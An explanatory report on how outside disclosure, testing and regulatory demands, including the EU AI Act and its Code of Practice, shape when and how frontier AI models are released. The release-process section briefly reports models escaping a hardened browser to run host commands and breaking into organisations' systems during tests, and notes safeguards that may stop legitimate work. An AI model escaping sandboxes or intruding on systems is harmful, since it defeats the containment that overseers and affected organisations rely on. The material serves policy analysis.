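# How outside disclosure and due-diligence demands affect when and how frontier AI models are released

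## What a model release involves and who can make demands on it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. A few companies train such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in the United States. They offer them through chat products and through programming interfaces that other firms use to build their own software. Releasing a model means deciding when it becomes available and setting its release conditions, which cover who may use it, where, for what, and with which safeguards.

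Governments, business customers, investors and the public try to influence model releases by asking for published test results, access for outside testers, audits and contract terms. Some of these requests are legally binding, but many are not. The stage of the release process at which a request arrives strongly affects whether it moves the release date, or changes who gets the model and what the model will do.

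### From training to general release

OpenAI described the release of GPT-6 Astra in unusual detail in *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model became available that September. The steps are typical, though other developers arrange them differently.

Training doesn't always have a clear end. While OpenAI prepared Astra for release, it held back and then restarted large training runs for future versions of the same model. Developers also don't release every model they train. Anthropic had no plan to release an internal "Model 2" that seemed stronger than its best public line, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff usually use a model before customers do, and developers may set conditions on that use too. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal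 use", in which the model must pass tests of whether it behaves as intended before employees may use it.

The developer then runs its own pre-deployment evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. Astra scored 100% when OpenAI ran it on a public benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. Because some of that material might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and during that test Astra also found and used two flaws nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The policy requires stronger safeguards before a Critical model is released, so this finding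 lengthened the rest of the release process.

Outside testers may work alongside the developer's own team or after it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access lets testers only send prompts and read the output. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal values and retrain it on their own data, and white-box access gives them full access to its internals. Deeper access lets testers find more but puts more trade secrets at risk. The time testers have matters as much as their level of access. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues judge that testers with three weeks or less can run existing tools but usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones.

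The developer then builds and tests safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers (programs that screen for misuse) and set up monitoring that can halt a task. It then tested these safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past them. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in this test set, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This stage alone can determine the release date. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

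Documents come near the end of a release. The main one is the system card, a developer's account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI promised to publish Astra's system card on launch day, so the public could read it only after the company had decided to release the model. Developers have sometimes published system cards after launch.

Many strong models then go through a restricted release, to selected organisations only. Astra went first to members of OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview at this stage for longer. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* reports that in June 2026 the company admitted roughly 150 more organisations in more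 than 15 countries but still withheld the model from the public. Restricted release can itself be a safeguard. One developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists staged release "to prepare the external ecosystem" among its protective measures.

General release does not close the matter. Developers adjust safeguards afterwards, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra's, and they sometimes withdraw a model.

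### Forms of demand, and who makes them

A document duty requires a developer to publish or file information by a set time. Nobody has to approve the document, so the developer may release the model as soon as the document is ready, or earlier if the deadline falls after launch.

A release gate is a step or approval required before a model can be released. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a strong version, in which regulators could authorise high-risk models based on independent tests. If the results fell short, regulators could require more tests, further training or extra safeguards. Such a gate has no fixed length, because regulators may refuse authorisation. The American scheme is much weaker. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may choose to give the government access to certain models for up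 to 30 days before release. TechTarget reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and that the final order rules out turning the scheme into a licence or permit. Developers also set their own gates, such as OpenAI's blocking evaluation.

Recall power lets an authority restrict or withdraw a model that is already out. Export law was used this way in June 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that US restrictions led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers until officials lifted the restrictions. Recall power doesn't set a launch date, but it can affect one because a developer that fears a recall has reason to consult officials before release.

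Regulators draw their authority from statute and can use any of the three forms that the law gives them. Security agencies often have expertise and influence but no legal right to see a model. The US testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* uses a newer name for it, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute. Developers can refuse voluntary testing. In September 2026, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that both companies would deny the institute access to new models, in Anthropic's case for the second time in a month.

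Buyers can make demands of a developer because they can sign with another supplier instead. Before they sign or renew a contract, they carry out procurement due diligence, which means checking the supplier and its product. TechTarget interviewed two security executives about the federal review. One said it could be a "trust signal in procurement", and the other expected it to become an unofficial requirement. They made these predictions within weeks of the order, and no contract had yet confirmed them. A government can also make demands as a buyer, sometimes for less caution. In February 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said this was because Amodei had refused to remove safeguards, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*.

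The law requires any company selling shares to the public to make disclosures to investors, but this duty sets no conditions on releasing a model. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. One is that new models may arrive too fast for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company also tells investors that it must balance their financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose.

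The public acts mostly through the press and elections. In September 2026, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

### Date, access and behaviour

A demand can change when a model is released, who gets access to it, or its safeguards and behaviour. These changes are easy to confuse because headline writers call all of them delays.

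In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to let the government approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Selected partners could use the model while everyone else waited.

Astra's safeguards changed how the system behaved. OpenAI warned that they would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and that the system might slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. It gave the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The launch date alone does not show most of these effects.

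A demand may also change one aspect of a release instead of another. A developer under pressure may keep its release date by narrowing access or making the model refuse more requests, while one with more time may delay the release to avoid those restrictions. A demand may therefore have succeeded even if the release date didn't change.

### When a demand costs time

In project planning, the critical path is the chain of steps that sets the earliest possible finishing date. Release is delayed only if this path gets longer. Suppose a developer's own tests take 21 days, a review takes 30 days, and nothing else holds the model back. These figures are illustrative, though the 30-day review matches the longest period in the American order.

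| Demand added to the developer's tests | Earliest release | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 21 | None |
| 30-day outside review, started on the same day | Day 30 | 9 days |
| 30-day outside review, started after the tests end | Day 51 | 30 days |
| 10-day document duty, run in parallel | Day 21 | None |

If the developer's tests take *a* days, and a review of *r* days starts *s* days after those tests begin, the review delays the release by *s* + *r* − *a* days, or zero if that sum is negative. Once the slack is used up, each further day's wait before the review starts delays the release by a day. The required document adds no delay only if its writers can start by day 11. If the law requires the document to include the final test results, much of the writing has to wait until day 21, and the release has to wait for the document.

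An early outside review delays a release less, but models keep changing, and Charnock and colleagues point out that the version testers receive may differ too much from the one the developer eventually releases. A late review examines the right model but delays its release. The same researchers report that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. That is about 28 calendar days, which would add a week in the example above if the review started at once. The single week that testers of the two Claude models had would not add any delay.

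The table simplifies real reviews. If a review finds a fault, the developer repairs and retests the model, which may take longer than the review itself. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, which may extend the developer's own 21 days. Companies plan launches months ahead, according to TechTarget, so a developer that knows a review is coming can set a later release date to allow for it. The model can then launch on schedule even though the review delayed it.

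### Attributing a delay

To decide whether outsiders caused a change, one needs answers to five questions:

1. Was there an earlier planned date?
2. Who asked for the change?
3. Did they have legal power to require it?
4. What changed: the date, the access, or the safeguards and behaviour?
5. What would probably have happened otherwise?

The public often can't tell how long a release was delayed. OpenAI wrote that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" but gave no original date. Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 is a partial exception. The company moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which carried a CNN report. News reports differed on what had been delayed. Johnson applied the six weeks to the public release of the latest model,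 while Scripps News and KTVU applied them to training. The second reading fits Amodei's words better, because he described the pause in general release separately and tied it to better classifiers rather than to a number of weeks. It is not known how much a later start to training will delay a launch.

Developers keep release schedules secret because a published date would help rivals time their own launches and give customers a reason to wait. CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model* quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The White House has also withheld information. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it completed its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 and had still not published it in September, so outsiders could not see what the government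 was asking of developers. Much of what outsiders know about GPT-5.6 comes from a leak. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relies on a report in *The Information* of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff.

Developers also have reasons to be selective about the cause they give. Safety sounds better than a weak model or a shortage of computing power, and a company with several reasons can choose which to give. Blaming officials deflects customers' anger, but keeping quiet about an official's request protects relations with a government that may also be a buyer. Shareholders give companies a reason not to appear too cautious, since analysts could judge Anthropic "slow and too safe" if OpenAI released a stronger chatbot first, as SAN warned before the flotation.

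The audience may also affect how a company describes what it gives up for safety. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the October prospectus played down the company's willingness to pay for safety. Five weeks later, and eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei wrote for the general public that the company had accepted "costly delays". Both the prospectus and Amodei's account may be sincere, and policy may have changed in between.

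Amodei also openly uses the delay to argue for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for legislation and presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of the company's belief in those principles. This makes the delay hard to classify as either a response to outside pressure or a free choice. Anthropic said that no incident had prompted the delay, but it followed a summer in which several developers' models, including Anthropic's, had broken into other organisations' systems. For the fifth question, then, a developer's explanation is weak evidence on its own. It deserves more trust when something the company did not write supports it, such as an official's dated request or a clause in a customer's contract.

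## What economic models predict about disclosure and delay

A developer's own explanation of its choices is weak evidence, so it is useful to consider what a company in its position would gain from disclosing information or delaying a release. Economists have studied disclosure since the early 1980s, mostly in consumer goods and company accounts. Models of races between firms address delay, and several papers from 2026 apply them to frontier AI.

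### Why silence can count as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 that sellers can have reason to disclose quality even when no law requires it. Suppose a seller knows the quality of its product, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. If no seller disclosed anything, buyers would pay 0.5, so every seller above 0.5 would earn more by proving its quality. Once those sellers have disclosed, buyers know that any remaining product is worth less than 0.5 and pay only 0.25 for it, so sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 now want to disclose too. The price of undisclosed products keeps halving until only the very worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. Where it happens, a disclosure law changes nothing, because sellers have already disclosed.

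The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Sellers can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.
- Disclosure costs nothing.
- Buyers know that the seller has evidence.
- Buyers notice silence and draw the right conclusion from it.
- Buyers agree on which results are good.

Sellers often behave as if some of the conditions for unravelling do not hold. In 1998 the National Restaurant Association fought a rule requiring restaurants in Los Angeles County to display hygiene grades. If unravelling had worked, only the dirtiest restaurants would have had a reason to object.

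Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary disclosure* (1983) dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. In a simplified version of his argument, product quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and disclosure costs *c*. If sellers with quality above *t* disclose and the rest stay silent, buyers pay *t*/2 for a silent seller's product, because that is the average quality of those products. A seller that discloses quality *q* is paid *q* and keeps *q* − *c*. A seller with quality exactly *t* must earn the same either way, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

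With *c* = 0.2, sellers disclose only above 0.4, and buyers pay 0.2 for a silent product.

| Quality | Earnings if it discloses | Earnings if silent | Choice | Loss if a law makes it disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Disclose | None |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Disclose | None |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Stay silent | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | Stay silent | 0.3 |

When disclosure costs 0.2, 40% of sellers stay silent, and at a cost of 0.5 or more nobody discloses. Silence is ambiguous because some silent sellers, such as one with a quality of 0.3, are better than the price suggests but would gain less than 0.2 by proving it. Buyers are still right on average, because they pay 0.2 for silent products, whose average quality is 0.2. A mandate would therefore make the silent 40% spend money without correcting any average mistake by buyers. Its benefit has to come from what people do with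 the information, such as avoiding the worst products or pressing sellers to fix them.

Ronald Dye (1985) assumed that disclosure is free but that buyers cannot tell whether a seller has any information. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and three in four sellers know their own quality. A seller with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one with no information. Buyers pay one third when a seller discloses nothing, so informed sellers with quality below one third stay silent. If nearly every seller is informed, that price falls towards zero and unravelling returns, with almost all informed sellers disclosing.

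### Which safety tests developers would publish unasked

For an AI developer, writing up a test is usually the smaller part of the cost of disclosure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) identifies two larger costs: published details may help people misuse a model, and they may reveal trade secrets. It proposes tiered disclosure, in which the public gets summaries and vetted researchers get the sensitive material under agreed terms. This lowers *c*, the disclosure cost in Verrecchia's model. If *c* fell from 0.2 to 0.05, the share of sellers who stay silent would fall from 40% to 10% without any law requiring disclosure.

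Dye's model suggests that disclosure also depends on the kind of test. Buyers expect a large developer to have run the well-known benchmarks, so a missing score looks suspicious. They don't expect results from an unusual test devised by a small internal team, so the developer can withhold a bad one without raising suspicion. One would therefore expect developers to publish results from familiar tests without being asked and to be more selective about unfamiliar ones.

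The assumption that buyers agree on which results are good fits frontier AI badly. A hospital may take GPT-6 Astra's escape from a hardened web browser as a warning, while a security firm may take it as a reason to buy. A developer can therefore gain by publishing an alarming capability result, and a system card with many such results doesn't prove that the developer put candour before sales. Developers have a stronger incentive to withhold evidence of weak safeguards, because it doesn't appeal to any comparable group of buyers.

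The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens a company's reason to prevent them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a language-model provider that sells to several competing application firms. Competition generally led the application firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the provider could invest too little because it did not receive the full value of its safety work. If real supply chains work this way, a buyer's safety demand does more good if it reaches the model's developer than if it stops at the application firm.

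A mandate should therefore change behaviour most where disclosure is expensive, where outsiders don't know what tests exist, or where those harmed aren't customers. These models don't cover timing, so they don't predict whether the extra disclosure would also delay a launch. That depends on whether the disclosure work lies on the critical path.

### How a mandate could reduce testing

A law can require a developer to publish the tests it runs without requiring it to run any. Dye's example, with a developer that can choose whether to test, shows the risk that the developer will skip tests to avoid publishing the results.

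Without the law, a developer that skips the test stays silent and earns one third. If it tests, it publishes a result above one third and hides anything worse. That earns it five ninths on average (a one-in-three chance of the silent price, plus what it earns from good results), so the test is worth two ninths before its cost. If the law applies and everyone obeys it, silence means only that the developer has no result, so buyers pay one half. Testing also earns one half on average, because the developer must publish bad results along with good ones. Testing therefore brings no commercial gain, and a developer that cared only about price would not test.

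Real developers also test to find faults and decide which safeguards a model needs, so they are unlikely to stop testing altogether. The risk that they will skip tests to avoid reporting the results is greatest for optional tests that mainly produce an embarrassing number. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring the tests as well as the reports.

Legal liability also gives companies a reason to learn less about their risks, since a written result can later show that they knew of a danger. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which would legally protect companies that report risks. Einhorn and Ziv (2007) found a different reason for ordinary companies to learn less. Managers can measure some parts of a business but not others, and this imbalance distorts their operating decisions, which makes them less inclined to gather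 and disclose information. An AI developer might likewise train its model to do well on the risks it has to report and neglect the rest.

### What waiting costs when rivals do not wait

Disclosure may delay a developer's launch as well as cost it money, and how much the delay hurts the developer depends on its competitors. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave the standard account of this competition in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). In their model, teams compete to build a powerful AI first, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. Because the winner gains so much, a team may accept a risk of disaster that it would refuse if it were alone. Teams also take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, which suggests that openness does not always help.

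*To regulate or not* (2019) presents a later model in which safe developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly than unsafe ones over a set number of development rounds. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β. In several of the paper's illustrations, α is 2 and β is 1. A firm that alone gives up 0.1 units of capability then loses about 18% of its current profit. If both give up 0.1 units, each loses about 10%. A rule that binds both firms still reduces each firm's profit, but by less, because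 neither loses ground to the other.

The rule also buys some safety, which may be worth more than the lost profit. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and when the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh condense that risk into one number, the effective hazard. With α and β as above and safety advancing at half the firms' top speed, the outcomes are:

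| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing; permanent joint restraint breaks down |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or joint restraint |
| Above 1 | Joint restraint; a race at full speed whatever happens breaks down |

A binding rule is most clearly useful in the middle band of hazard levels, where both firms would be better off holding back together but neither can bring that about by slowing down on its own. For example, suppose the hazard is 0.9 and a firm is slightly ahead of a rival committed to racing. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research until the rival catches up, and then races again, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is only about 1.5%, but a profit-maximising firm would still race. Below a hazard of 0.5, both firms earn more by racing, so a common rule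 reduces their profits and both would probably lobby against it.

These results assume two self-interested firms and a known risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the premise that racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. It argues that the rewards of racing may be smaller than they look and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does accept that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors.

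A laboratory experiment gives the theory some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants who fell behind chose it more often. Participants played for experimental payoffs and had no boards, lawyers or customers, so the experiment is better evidence that a race encourages unsafe choices than of how far a company would act on that incentive.

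### When a review hides progress from rivals

Whether firms can hold back together may depend on how soon each sees what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh extended their model so that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys an AI model. A firm could then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responded. When the risk of disaster was high enough, the firms could sustain restraint however long the gap between building and deploying. In a middle range of risk, they could do so only if the gap was short enough.

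A release gate that holds back a finished model for confidential review lengthens the time that competitors cannot see it, and so might encourage the racing that the review was meant to discourage. Publishing the model's capabilities when the review starts would avoid this. Fudenberg and Koh make a similar case for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and report on its internal progress.

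Faster news about a rival does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied firms that can stop for good but learn of a rival's stop only after a delay. When news is very slow, endless racing is self-sustaining because a firm that stops may wait too long for its rival to follow. Faster news tempts each firm to keep going until it sees the other stop. In one example, each firm believes there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational and otherwise expects it never to stop. An agreement to stop together breaks down once the average delay falls below about 2.3 time units, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6. A modest gain in transparency could therefore do harm when trust is this low.

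In one economic model of release timing, giving only defenders early access to a new AI model works better than releasing it to everyone at once or withholding it from everyone. Software companies by convention get 90 days to fix a reported flaw before its finder makes it public, and *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an AI developer should give defenders a similar head start. In the paper's model, a defender must find a flaw, then write, test and ship a repair, and wait for users to install it. An attacker needs only a working exploit and can sometimes derive one from the repair itself. The attacker keeps this advantage if both sides get the AI model at once or if neither does. The best length for the early-access period balances the defenders' gain against the developer's cost of waiting.

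Mozilla provided a real example of the benefit when it used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before any public release of the AI model. The economic model's numbers are less reliable, because Landolt and colleagues took their estimates of AI capability from a panel of language models instead of experts. They also assume that the developer values defenders' welfare and that attackers have no equally good AI model from another source. If a rival is about to release one, the head start is less valuable and waiting has a greater downside.

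These models predict the direction of effects, such as more disclosure when its cost falls, and the conditions under which those directions hold, but not how many days a given demand will add to a release. The sizes depend on quantities that outsiders can't readily observe, including the commercial cost of publishing a result and the number of customers a developer loses by launching second. Small changes in these quantities can matter. In the disclosure example, raising *c* from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the silent share from 40% to 60%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* does estimate the size of the incentive to race, and separates it into parts due to impatience, risk imposed on others and the contest itself. A common rule should act most directly on the contest part. These estimates are conditional on an assumed period of very rapid AI progress.

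### Evidence from drug-review deadlines

Drug approval records provide evidence on the narrower question of whether a fixed deadline makes a review worse. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects fees from drug companies and aims to make its decisions by target dates. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, reported that approvals bunched just before those dates and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later.

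The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter then admitted errors the agency had found, said the FDA's own records also contained errors, and published revised figures. The main revised figure, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, was a 15% chance of a severe safety problem for 88 drugs approved near deadlines between 1993 and 2005. Carpenter maintained that this risk was higher than for other drugs.

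Fifteen per cent of 88 is about 13 drugs, so the result is sensitive to how researchers classify a handful of cases, which the two sides disputed. Throckmorton's point confirms the bunching, but it also means that drugs approved well before the deadline may be an unusual group, perhaps because their applications were simple. Difficult applications could take until the deadline and carry more risk even if nobody rushed. The study is a reasonable basis for suspicion about deadlines, but a weaker one for any particular estimate of the harm.

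The comparison with AI fails in an important way because a drug company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, whereas under the voluntary American scheme for AI models, a developer may release a model once the window of up to 30 days ends. An FDA official short of time can still refuse or ask for more data, but a hurried AI tester is more likely to leave tests unfinished than to approve something too soon. A drug's formula also stays fixed after approval, while a developer can change a model and its safeguards in the week after launch. The FDA has decades of similar decisions and a system for recording withdrawals and new warnings. Frontier developers release a few models a year, and when one causes harm, investigators may struggle to trace the harm to a skipped test.

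## What European Union law requires before and after a model is placed on the market

European Union law does not require frontier models to get the kind of approval before release that the FDA requires for new drugs. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers to assess risks, keep documents and report serious incidents. It also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, demand that a developer change or withdraw a model. The rules most likely to delay a launch are in a Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act.

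### Which models and which launches count

The Act gives every developer of a general-purpose model a basic set of duties and adds heavier ones for models with "systemic risk". This means risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ of these steps a second, would reach the threshold in about 12 days.

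Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission "within two weeks" of meeting this condition or of learning that its model will meet it. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the notice can fall due during training, long before launch. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the model keeps its status unless the Commission is persuaded. The Commission may also designate a model on its own initiative, and the developer must then wait six months before asking it to reconsider. Article 52 does not require the developer to delay a launch until the Commission has made these decisions.

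Several later deadlines depend on "placing on the market", which the Act defines as first making a model available in the EU. Making available covers any commercial supply "for distribution or use", paid or free, according to the definition reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. A restricted release to a few European companies can therefore trigger those deadlines, while a release only to American customers would not meet this definition.

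EU law may still apply to a model that is kept inside the company. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes, but it does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* also excludes from the exception internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

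Because a European launch triggers these requirements, a developer short of time can release its model elsewhere first. Companies have already held AI products back from Europe over data-protection law. European requirements may therefore change where people can use a model without affecting the date of its first release.

### What the Act itself requires

Article 53 contains the basic duties. A developer must:

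- keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the authorities "upon request"
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used in training.

Developers of freely licensed open models escape the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

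Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The article doesn't specify a number of testing days, mention outside evaluators, or require developers to send their results to anyone before launch.

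Even so, Article 55 limits when a developer can lawfully launch. It covers risks from "the development, the placing on the market" and the use of a model, and a developer can hardly mitigate the risks of a launch without examining them first. The Act therefore implies some work before release but does not specify how long it should take. These duties apply from 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* states that the rules become enforceable in 2027 for models already on the market by that date.

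### The Code of Practice, step by step

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission says the last is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The Code turns Article 55 into ten commitments with much more specific timing (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

A developer writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will measure systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable. The people responsible inside the company must approve the Framework within four weeks of the Article 52 notice and "no later than two weeks before placing the model on the market". The Commission's AI Office must receive it within five business days of approval, so the Office should have it at least about a week before launch. The two-week wait matters mainly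 to newcomers, because an established developer already has a Framework and only needs to keep it up to date.

During development, the company runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as when a certain amount of computing has been used. Before launch, it carries out a full assessment. For each risk, it defines measurable tiers, usually based on what the model can do, and includes at least one tier the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that its tests have missed a capability.

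Signatories to the Code then decide whether to launch the model, and "will only proceed" if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, they must add safeguards and reassess the model, and as necessary withhold it, restrict its availability or recall it. The listed safeguards include staged access, starting with vetted users, so a developer can satisfy the Code by narrowing a release instead of postponing it.

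The developer controls this release gate and can launch the model without the AI Office agreeing that the risks are acceptable. Signatories must explain their decision in a Model Report and state any conditions under which their reasoning would fail.

#### When outsiders must test the model

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model "in addition to internal model evaluations". Samwald and colleagues allow two exceptions:

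- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It may not score materially higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must not foresee any materially different risk scenario.
- The developer searched early and could not find qualified evaluators. A public call open for 20 business days is the example given, and the developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks.

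A smaller or cheaper version of an existing model might meet the first exception. A new flagship model usually will not, because developers release flagships to offer more capability. The second exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking a launch indefinitely, but it gives developers less reason to search hard for them.

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations, not as a fixed minimum. This standard applies to the developer's own evaluation teams as well as outside evaluators, so outside testing adds time only if it starts later or takes longer than internal testing. A developer can shorten the wait by starting evaluations on an earlier version of the model, because the Code lets it reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

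Evaluators should also have adequate computing power and technical support and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The 20-day figure does not include the staff time needed to prepare that access.

#### When the Model Report falls due

The Model Report contains much more than a typical public system card needs to. It includes all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a description of how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months. A signatory must give the AI Office access to the report "by the time they place a model on the market". The signatory can therefore file it on launch day, which may leave the Office no time to read it before the public can use the model.

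A signatory may file its full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it provides an interim report "without delay". The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable and whether the model materially changes the wider risk landscape. The extension gives the company more time to write, but it must still finish its risk assessment before launch.

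The rule for updating a report can be stricter than the rule for the original. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the report's earlier reasoning, for example by giving the model new tools, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. A company that often upgrades a model may therefore have to do this several times a year. The developer must also update the reports for its most capable models every six months, with exceptions such as when a stronger model will follow in less than a month.

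#### After launch

Signatories must keep monitoring the model and give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to it. They may not delay publication of those evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

The deadline for an initial incident report depends on the harm. A developer has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These deadlines apply after launch and so cannot delay it, but an incident may require a new risk assessment and so affect the next release.

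### What the Commission can demand

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request a developer's documents and any further information it needs to judge compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if those documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate systemic risks across the EU. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

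Under Article 93, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", ask a developer to comply with its duties, add safeguards, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It may ask for safeguards only if an earlier evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The clause on restriction and recall does not repeat that condition, so it is open to dispute how much evidence the Commission needs for its most severe measure.

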